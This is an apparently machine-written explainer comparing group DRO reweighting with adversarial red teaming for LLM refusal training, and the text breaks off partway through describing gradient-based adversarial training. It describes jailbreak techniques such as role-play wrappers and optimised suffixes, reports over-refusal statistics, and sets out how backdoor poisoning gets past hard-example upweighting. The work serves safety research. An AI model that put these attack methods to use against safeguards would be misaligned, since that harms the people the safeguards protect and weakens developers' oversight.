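# Group distributionally robust training compared with adversarial red teaming for language model safety

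## What would it mean to replace red teaming with reweighting?

Large language models learn mostly by predicting text, and nothing in that first stage of training stops them from helping with fraud or weapons. Developers then add safety training to make the models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. After this training, a model often refuses most harmful requests but still fails on a few kinds of prompt.

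Developers can work on a model's weak spots in two ways. One is to reweight the training data so that the prompts the model handles worst count for more. The best-known method of this sort, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), sorts the examples into groups and minimises the loss on the worst group. The other way is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make the model behave unsafely, and developers train the model on what they find. Reweighting needs no attacker, so if it worked as well, developers could skip much of this expensive searching.

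### How a model learns to refuse

The basic recipe is short. Developers pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers, then fine-tune the model to imitate both. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i;\theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j;\theta)$$

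Here $x_h$ is a harmful prompt and $y_r$ its refusal, $x_b$ is a harmless prompt and $y_a$ its helpful answer, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. In the simplest case, the loss $\ell$ is the negative log-probability the model gives to the target answer. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two groups of prompts. So refusal training already involves a crude kind of reweighting, in which the developer fixes the weight by hand.

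The datasets can be tiny. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used 80 harmful requests with eight stock refusals, plus 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses two harmless prompts for every harmful one and draws the refusals from 20 templates so that the model doesn't overfit to a single wording. On plainly worded requests, even a small amount of this data has a large effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

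Training on such pairs also ties refusal to the harmless parts of a harmful request. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, includes asking for help and making a video. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful intent from their training prompts and gave the harmless remainders to a Llama 3 model that initially had almost no tendency to refuse. The model refused 3.6% of them before refusal training, all of them after training on harmful examples alone ($\alpha = 1$), and still 71% with $\alpha$ at 0.2.

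This is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Different data helped more. Replacing about 22,000 generic harmless instructions with 248 prompts built from those remainders cut refusals on one set of ordinary user questions from 57% to 21%, though a few more harmful requests got through.

OpenAI has partly moved away from the comply-or-refuse scheme. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two prompts that sought the same hazardous technical information. OpenAI's o3 model refused the one that sounded malicious and answered the neutral one in full. For GPT-5, they scored each answer for safety and for helpfulness and multiplied the two scores, so an unsafe answer scored zero however the user had phrased the question. This shifts the focus from the prompt to the output, but training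 still requires a set of prompts, and reweighting and red teaming both concern the choice of those prompts.

### Jailbreaks, and what an average can hide

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play story, some rephrase or translate it, and others append a string of characters that an optimisation program has found. The underlying request stays the same, so a model that saw harmful requests only in plain form during training has seen just one of the many ways to present them.

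Suppose 95% of the harmful prompts in a test are plain and 5% use role-play. A model that refuses every plain prompt and none of the role-play prompts scores 95%. Ordinary training has the same problem. It minimises the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and a model can do badly on a rare group without raising that average much.

The effect appears in real models even without jailbreaks. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights and found group-level failures that the overall rates hide. On a benchmark of prompts about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata, a smaller model from India, gave harmful answers to 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the worst figure for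 any group in any of the 21 models.

### The two jobs of red teaming

Early safety teams worked in rounds in which people attacked the model, developers fixed the failures, and people attacked it again. *Active Attacks* (2025) traces the automated version to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 had one language model write the attacks and a classifier score the replies. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Twenty described the work as a search through a space of prompts far too large to cover.

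The results of that search serve two purposes, which discussions of "replacing red teaming" tend to conflate. The first is to supply new training examples. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection (instructions that an outsider plants in material an AI agent reads), calls it common practice to run an automated attacker and then train on its successes, because writing attacks by hand does not scale. The largest documented case is OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, in which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a population of defenders against one another, mainly on prompt injections, and then used the attacker's output in training GPT-5.6. They did so because existing collections of attacks are limited in size and models quickly overfit to the patterns in them, a problem that bears directly on reweighting.

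Red teaming's other purpose is to measure what still fails, and OpenAI also uses GPT-Red for this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes red teaming that shows a weakness exists, for which one harmful answer is enough, from red teaming that measures a failure rate. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 520 prompts without a failure barely distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

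Reweighting cannot supply new examples. Given training prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it chooses non-negative weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that sum to one and trains the model to minimise $\sum_i q_i\,\ell(x_i)$, so a prompt outside the list gets no weight. Reweighting can make better use of the prompts on the list, and the model may generalise from them to others.

Training on fixed data can protect a model against unfamiliar attacks. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on fixed data in which the same seven disguises appeared on both harmful and harmless requests. Across 15 families of attack absent from the training data, the average attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 9.7%. This gain came from how they built the data, so it isn't evidence about the effect of reweighting.

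Reweighting can also depend on earlier attacks to supply its prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) uses no attacker in its training loop. It takes existing jailbreak prompts, checks how often the model fails on each, and trains on the hardest. But the prompts come from WildJailbreak, a dataset built using tactics mined from real jailbreaks.

Reweighting is less suited to replacing red teaming for measurement. Group DRO tracks every group's loss during training, so a developer who monitors those losses, preferably on held-out examples, will know which listed group is doing worst. The losses don't cover groups that nobody listed. A published attack suite can fill some of the gap, but it comes from other people's red teaming. A developer who stopped searching for failures altogether would learn about new ones from users. Measurement therefore still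 needs red teaming, and the claim worth testing is that reweighting can replace it as a source of training examples.

### Four measures that disagree

The result of any such test depends on what the tester counts. The table below describes a hypothetical model. The tester tries two attacks on each of 100 harmful requests, for 200 attempts in total, and separately asks 100 harmless questions on the same topics.

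| Group | Harmful requests | Role-play attack succeeds | Suffix attack succeeds | Share of attempts that succeed | Requests that fall to at least one attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60 | 0 | 6 | 5% | 6 (10%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Weapons | 30 | 3 | 3 | 10% | 5 (17%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Harassment | 10 | 6 | 2 | 40% | 7 (70%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| All | 100 | 9 | 11 | 10% | 18 (18%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

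The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests attacked, that end in a harmful answer. The average ASR over all 200 attempts is 10%. The worst-group ASR is the highest rate in any group, here 40% for harassment. The best-of-all ASR is the share of requests on which at least one attack in the suite succeeds, here 18%. Of the three, it comes closest to describing an attacker who can try every attack and needs only one to succeed. The over-refusal rate is 15%, and most over-refusals are in the weapons group, where the attacks are only moderately successful.

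Now suppose that reweighting cuts the successful attempts on harassment from 8 to 2, but those on fraud rise from 6 to 12. Every group now has an ASR of 10%, so the worst-group ASR has dropped from 40% to 10% while the average is unchanged. The best-of-all ASR could rise to 20% if the two attacks succeed on different requests. Whether the model has become safer depends on which of these measures the reader cares about.

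The gap between average and worst-case attack success is just as large in published results. *MixAT* (Dékány and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attacks on R2D2, a defence that trains a model against optimised suffixes. The suffix attack never succeeded, but persuasive rephrasings succeeded on 65% of requests and human-written jailbreaks on 45%. The seven success rates average about 21%, while at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had already used this kind of worst-case measure, counting a request as lost if any of 28 attacks worked on it.

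Papers define their terms differently, so comparing their results can be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" (ASR) suggests a share of attacks, when most published figures are shares of requests. Wallace and colleagues define ASR as the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, which is a best-of measure, although the name doesn't indicate that. Xue and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, whether or not it contains anything harmful.

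Over-refusal has to be measured alongside all of these, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of only −0.03. Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark while complying with 11.7% of the harmful ones. But when a developer pushes a single model towards refusal, over-refusal usually rises as harmful compliance falls. When Wu and colleagues applied ordinary refusal training to a Qwen model, its refusals of disguised harmful requests rose from 22% to 36%, and its refusals of tricky harmless ones rose from 26% to 79%.

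### Three versions of the claim

"Reweighting can replace red teaming" could mean any of the following, with red teaming in its role as a source of training examples.

- Full replacement: a developer who reweights existing data well needs no attacker at all.
- Replacement for known attack types: reweighting is enough against the kinds of jailbreak that the data already contains, and the developer needs an attacker only to find new kinds.
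- Addition: the attacker stays, and reweighting decides how much each of its examples counts.

Reweighting cannot fully replace red teaming if models trained against an attacker resist unfamiliar attacks that get past reweighted models. To replace red teaming only for known types of attack, the reweighted model has to do as well as the red-teamed one on those types, including on new attacks tuned to it. Adding reweighting to red teaming requires the least evidence, since it only has to improve on training against the same attacker with equal weights.

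The stronger versions are appealing mostly because adversarial red teaming is expensive. R2D2 takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a model of 7 billion parameters, which is inconvenient for a university group. GPT-Red used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, which is out of reach for nearly everyone. Building the attacker is also a burden. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) notes that most red-teaming frameworks depend on outside agents or separate unaligned models, which add complexity and expense. A team that fine-tunes an open model for its own product therefore has good reason to prefer changing the loss function.

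However, reweighting saves less compute than it appears to. To find their hard examples, Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each of 5,000 prompts, 320,000 in all, and used three classifiers to judge them. Red teaming also takes less compute than it used to, because some attacks now perturb the numerical vectors that represent a prompt instead of searching slowly over words.

No one in the research literature appears to defend replacing red teaming entirely with reweighting. Gupta and colleagues come closest to defending the version about known types, but they compare training on the hardest half of their prompts with training on a random half, and they don't test a model trained against an attacker. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies DRO to alignment to protect a model against shifts in what people prefer. In *Information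 Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) argue for adding reweighting to adversarial training, leaving the attack unchanged and changing only how the losses on its examples combine. Although they propose reweighting themselves, they cite evidence that meaningful robustness requires adversarial training.

No direct experiment seems to have trained one copy of a model with group DRO alone and another against an attacker, then run the same attacks on both. Without that comparison, any case for or against replacing red teaming with reweighting has to combine results from different models, datasets and attacks, so small differences in attack success rates deserve little weight.

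## How do group DRO and hard-example upweighting work?

Reweighting is much older than safety training for chatbots. Most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments on image and sentence classifiers between about 2016 and 2024. Those experiments show when changing the weights on training examples affects the model, and that it often has no effect.

### From the average to the worst group

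Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on training example $i$. Ordinary training (ERM) looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Group DRO needs one more piece of information, a label that assigns each example to one of $m$ groups. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $g$, which in practice means the average over the group's training examples. The objective is then

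$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

The earlier mix of 95% plain harmful requests and 5% role-play jailbreaks shows how the two objectives differ. If the plain requests have a loss of 0.1 and the role-play ones a loss of 2.0, the average is 0.195. A change to the model that cuts the role-play loss to 0.5 but raises the plain loss to 0.2 would raise the average to 0.215. The original model is therefore better under ERM, but the new one is better under group DRO because the worst group's loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5.

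The same objective has a second form, which explains the word "reweighting":

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

A weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and it equals that loss when all the weight is on the worst group, so the two forms have the same value. In the second form, an imaginary opponent picks the mixture of groups that gives the model the highest loss. The set of mixtures the opponent can choose from is called the ambiguity set.

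In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied this objective to large neural networks. Their best-known test, Waterbirds, places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, so a model can score well using only the background. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

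They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other. In MultiNLI, words like "never" too often indicate a contradiction. All three datasets have a shortcut that works for most examples but fails on a small group. A safety-trained model would have a similar fault if it refused requests with alarming words but missed the same requests in calmer wording.

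### One step of the algorithm

In principle a developer could find the worst group at every step and train only on that. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs moves the weights gradually. At each step it multiplies every group's weight by the exponential of that group's loss times a step size $\eta$, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

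$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The model then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss, and the cycle repeats. For example, three groups could have equal weights and losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2, with the step size set to 1.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight | Weight after a second step at the same losses |
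|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Group C now accounts for more than half of the model's next update, and the weighted loss has risen from 0.57 to 0.79. With a step size of 0.1, the same losses would give weights of about 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, so a smaller step size shifts training towards the worst group more gradually. A group's weight depends on the sum of its past losses, so a group that was hard early on keeps a large weight until the other groups' totals catch up. Once the groups' current losses are equal, the weights stop changing.

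Group DRO spreads each group's weight evenly over its members. If the four Waterbirds groups have equal weight, each photograph of a waterbird on land counts about 21 times as much as under ERM.

The main expense of group DRO is labeling the examples by group, since the algorithm itself adds little computation. Sagawa and colleagues measured less than 5% extra running time for the same number of passes through the data. They also proved that the algorithm converges when the loss is a convex function of the parameters. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the evidence for networks is experimental.

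A simpler method is to fix the weights in advance, for example by weighting each group in inverse proportion to its size. This is importance weighting, an old statistical technique for correcting a sample whose make-up differs from the population's. Sagawa and colleagues tuned it carefully and compared it with group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy was fairly close on the two image tasks, at 88.0% on Waterbirds against 91.4% for group DRO, and 83.3% on CelebA against 88.9%. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%.

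A small group isn't always a hard one, so weights based on size can emphasise a group that is already easy. Group DRO sets its weights from the losses, so it can avoid upweighting such a group. In the convex case, some set of fixed weights always reproduces the group DRO solution, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues gave a toy example with two data points in which the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighting gives 1.0.

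### Reweighting without group labels

Developers often have no group labels, or don't trust the ones they have. They can instead weight each example according to its loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the long history of this practice through boosting, which concentrates on examples that earlier models got wrong, and focal loss, which shrinks the loss on examples the model already classifies well. DRO includes more formal versions of this weighting.

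Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. As a reweighting problem, it lets the opponent choose any example weights up to a cap:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_q \sum_i q_i \ell_i, \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

With 1,000 prompts and $\alpha = 0.05$, the 50 prompts with the highest loss share all the weight and the other 950 get none. CVaR is the average loss over those 50 prompts. Any group that makes up at least 5% of the data has an average loss no higher than CVaR, even if nobody has named the group. Reducing CVaR therefore lowers the upper limit on the average training loss of every such group, including implausible groups made of unrelated hard examples.

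A softer version charges the opponent for moving away from equal weights. The charge is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, multiplied by a constant $\tau$. The opponent's best reply then has a closed form, a log-sum-exp:

$$\max_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i \ell_i - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{equal weights}) \Big\} = \tau \log\Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau} \Big)$$

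The example weights for this objective are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. For three examples with losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2 and $\tau = 1$, the weights are 0.19, 0.25 and 0.56, the same as after one step of the group algorithm, and the objective is 0.68. Lowering $\tau$ moves the objective from the average loss towards the maximum loss. It is 0.58 at $\tau = 10$, close to the average of 0.57, and 1.09 at $\tau = 0.1$, close to the maximum of 1.2.

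Many papers put a hard limit $\delta$ on the divergence instead of penalizing it. The objective is then the minimum, over $\tau > 0$, of the same log-sum-exp expression plus $\tau\delta$. Zhang and colleagues use both a limit and a penalty to reweight adversarial examples in language-model training. In all these schemes, the adversary can only reweight the training examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) calls this a structural limitation.

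The simplest method, "Just Train Twice" (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), uses no opponent. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and lists the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data, with each listed example repeated many times. The first run is kept short because a model that had learned every training example would make no errors to list. Gupta and colleagues' method of finding hard jailbreak prompts works in much the same way, but uses sampled replies instead of a first model's errors.

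Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the three earlier datasets and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model has to classify as toxic or non-toxic. The figures below are accuracies on the worst group.

| Method | Group labels on training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
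| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but the share ranged from about half on MultiNLI to nearly all on CivilComments. On CivilComments, simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels did about as well as group DRO.

CVaR did much worse than JTT, although both upweight examples with high loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this to CVaR picking a new set of hard examples at every step. On Waterbirds, that set shifted between groups and at times included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's fixed list included nearly 90% of them. When they refreshed JTT's list every 10 epochs (full passes through the training data), worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they refreshed it every 50. A safety team that repeatedly reselects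 its hardest prompts could have the same problem, though nobody seems to have tested this on refusals.

JTT still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, below that of ERM. The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough.

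The specific examples on the list also matter little, as long as they come from the right groups. When Liu and colleagues replaced each listed Waterbirds image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy dropped by only 0.7 points. At least in this case, selecting hard examples was mostly a rough way of finding hard groups.

### When there is no loss left to reweight

A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit every example. Once each $\ell_i$ is close to zero, so is every weighted sum of them, and the opponent can barely raise the loss by changing the weights. The average loss and the worst-group loss are then both near their minimum on the training data, and any remaining weakness appears only on new examples.

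Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem. With standard settings, both ERM and group DRO reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group in all three datasets. On test data, the two methods had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA and differed by less than a point on MultiNLI. Waterbirds was a partial exception, where group DRO gained 17 points. Large gains appeared only when they kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong L2 penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early.

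| Worst-group test accuracy, ERM → group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% | 66.4% → 77.7% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, since a heavy penalty or a short run makes ERM worse on rare groups. It shows gains of about 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy falls by one to four points. When a model can't fit every example, the weights determine which ones it gets wrong.

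Small groups also generalized less well. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

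Byrd and Lipton (2018) had seen the same thing with fixed weights in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the heavier class dominated the predictions, but after 1,000 epochs the effect had vanished for most ratios. Models trained with very different class weights agreed on the average test image 82% of the time, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. An L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, didn't.

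The explanation is simplest for a linear classifier. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, long training with cross-entropy loss moves the boundary towards the position that leaves the widest margin between them. Giving an example a weight of three is the same as including three copies of it, and copies don't change where the widest margin lies. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) works out the theory for fixed weights.

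Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the argument to weights that change during training, which covers group DRO and most of its relatives. Their simplest proof concerns a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Whatever the weights are, each training step changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the data. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore reaches those same parameters, and the weights affect only the path taken during training.

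They proved a similar result for very wide networks and showed that mild regularisation doesn't help. In regression, if the penalised model still gets its training loss below a small $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unweighted training by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. To help, the penalty therefore has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen training performance, which fits what Sagawa and colleagues had found.

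In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues described a different obstacle, which applies even when the model still makes mistakes. They studied DRO over single examples with a limit on the divergence, of which KL-DRO is one case. Suppose the loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. The worst-case weighting then shifts weight onto the mistakes, so a model with more mistakes has a higher worst-case loss. Ranking models by their worst case therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their average (until the worst case reaches 100% error), and the robust objective selects the same model as ERM.

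Real training uses smoother losses. Hu and colleagues showed that with these losses, DRO amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They attributed this to DRO allowing too wide a range of distribution shifts, and proposed allowing only shifts with a known structure, as predefined groups do.

Later work narrowed these negative results. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the weights' vanishing effect to the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks exponentially as the model grows more confident. They replaced the loss's tail with one that shrinks more slowly, as a power of the margin. The final classifier then depends on the weights, and in their image experiments test accuracy was up to 9% better than with reweighted cross-entropy. Zhai and colleagues accepted this solution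 and also suggested more training data or a better starting model, since in their theory both determine where training ends. If that theory describes safety training at all well, red teaming has an advantage because it supplies new examples.

### Does this apply to fine-tuning a language model?

The negative theorems assume that training runs until the loss is near zero, but developers usually fine-tune pretrained language models for only a few epochs. Zhai and colleagues list this assumption, and the assumption that networks are linear or very wide, as limitations of their work, though they doubt that early stopping would make reweighting effective in real applications.

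The older experiments with BERT, a small language model from 2018, suggest that the length of training matters most. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the weights again had an effect early in training that faded later. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that an L2 penalty didn't help BERT, but early stopping produced a gain of 11 points.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained image models and BERT for a long time, balancing the classes by upweighting or repeating the rarer one. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, ending no better than without balancing. They think the models memorised the few examples they saw repeatedly. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse, as did removing some of the common class first and then repeating the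 rare examples less often.

Even a short run can leave almost no training loss, however, because a model with billions of parameters may learn a tiny refusal dataset in one or two passes. If its loss on every group of training prompts is then near zero, group DRO will do little more than ERM, even if new jailbreaks of the same kind still work. A developer can check for this by logging each group's loss on training and held-out prompts. If the training losses remain well apart, reweighting can still affect what the model learns. If only the held-out losses differ, the developer needs to stop training earlier or find more examples.

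A more recent test on larger language models exposed a different problem. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, fine-tuned four Llama models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to label messages between patients and clinicians. The training set had 1,268 sentences in nine very uneven categories. Standard group DRO made the three smaller models worse than plain fine-tuning, by an average of 1.9 points on the main categories and 1.6 on the subcategories. (The scores are F1, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of true labels found.)

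Fodeh and colleagues attribute the problem to noisy loss measurements. A training batch may contain few or no examples of a rare category, so its measured loss fluctuates, and the group weights fluctuate with it. Standard group DRO also gives every group some weight, and because the weights must sum to one, increasing the weight on one category leaves less for the others.

Their version averages each group's loss over time, raises the weight only of groups that stay hard, and caps the increase. It improved on plain fine-tuning for all four models, by an average of about 1.1 points of F1, compared with gains of 11 to 41 points in the classic experiments. Those experiments used datasets with a strong shortcut that failed on a known group, and labelling medical messages may not involve such a shortcut.

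Reweighting also applies when a model learns by trial and error rather than by imitating fixed answers. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* uses the group objective in this setting and groups prompts by difficulty instead of topic.

The theorems therefore don't rule out gains in safety fine-tuning, but the likely size of those gains is very uncertain. The two direct sets of language-model results show gains of 11 points for BERT on a task with a known shortcut and about one point for the Llama models. In both cases, standard group DRO failed until the researchers changed something.

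### Bad examples have high losses too

An example can be hard because it belongs to a neglected group or because its label is wrong, and the loss alone doesn't show which. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this ambiguity under data poisoning, where someone tampers with the training data. In their main test, mislabelled images carrying a hidden visual trigger made up 1% of the training set. The attack is meant to make the trained model misclassify any image with the trigger.

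GEORGE is a method that clusters the examples and runs group DRO on the clusters. Across five combinations of method, dataset and attack, JTT and GEORGE marked 98% to 100% of the poisoned images for upweighting. That was a higher share than the 93% to 97% they marked of the real smallest group, and they marked no more than 12.5% of the common groups.

The attack success rate here is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, so it isn't comparable to a jailbreak rate. On CelebA, it was 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned images out of the upweighted set by hand, and 97.7% when JTT ran as designed. Worst-group accuracy was 79% in both cases, so a developer who tracked only that number would have missed the attack. On Waterbirds, the same attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 20.4% with JTT, and from 0.4% to 15.8% with GEORGE.

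Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, no cut-off on the loss can fix this. Their proof concerns examples with flipped labels from the group that the first model classifies most confidently. The model gives each flipped label a very low probability, lower on average than the probability it gives the true label in any correctly labelled group. If these probabilities don't vary much within groups, the flipped examples almost always have a higher loss than the correctly labelled minority examples, so any cut-off low enough to select the minority also selects the flipped examples.

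Cleaning the data beforehand creates the opposite problem. A defence that removes outliers nearly eliminated the backdoor attack on a 10% sample of CelebA, but it also removed many of the rare faces. Worst-group accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers protected those faces from removal. Using the defence and the upweighting together didn't resolve the conflict.

These were image classifiers, and how strongly the effect carries over to refusal training is untested. But the mechanism requires only a mislabeled example with a high loss, which safety data can contain without any attacker. Suppose an annotator mistakes a harmless chemistry question for a dangerous one and pairs it with a refusal. A model that would have answered the question has a high loss on that example, so hard-example upweighting repeats it and pushes the model towards over-refusal.

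When group labels are trustworthy, group DRO is less exposed to bad examples than hard-example upweighting, because it divides a group's weight among all its members. One bad example in a group of thousands has little effect. In a group of 50, though, it carries 2% of the weight in the group's loss, and group DRO tends to raise the weight of small, hard groups.

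## How does training against a gradient-based attacker work?

Adversarial training lets an imaginary opponent change the training prompts themselves, whereas in DRO the opponent can only change how much each prompt counts. Researchers developed adversarial training mainly to protect image classifiers, and since 2024 several groups have adapted it to train language models to refuse harmful requests.

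### The objective

The standard form is again a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct output, $f_\theta$ the model and $T(x)$ the set of changes the attacker may make to $x$. The inner maximization finds the change to each training input that causes the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average of these worst-case losses, with every example weighted equally.

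Adversarial training differs most from reweighting once a model has learned its training data. If the loss is 0.01 on every harmful prompt, group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. But a slightly altered version of one prompt may have a loss of 3, and adversarial training searches for that version and trains on it.

The attacker still searches only near the training prompts. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error. The attacker may fail to find the worst change near a given prompt, or the prompts may cover too little of ordinary language. They argue that existing methods address only the first, and that this is why simple rewordings can still get past the model's defences.

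### One training step for a refusal model

An attack on a language model usually aims for a particular harmful answer, while an attack on an image classifier can succeed by producing any wrong label. Each training example therefore includes a harmful answer $\hat y$ as well as a harmful prompt $x$ and a refusal $y$. A training step then goes as follows.

1. With the model's parameters fixed, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the probability of the harmful answer.
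2. It changes the input to make that answer more likely, keeps the change within the allowed limit, and repeats. This is the inner loop.
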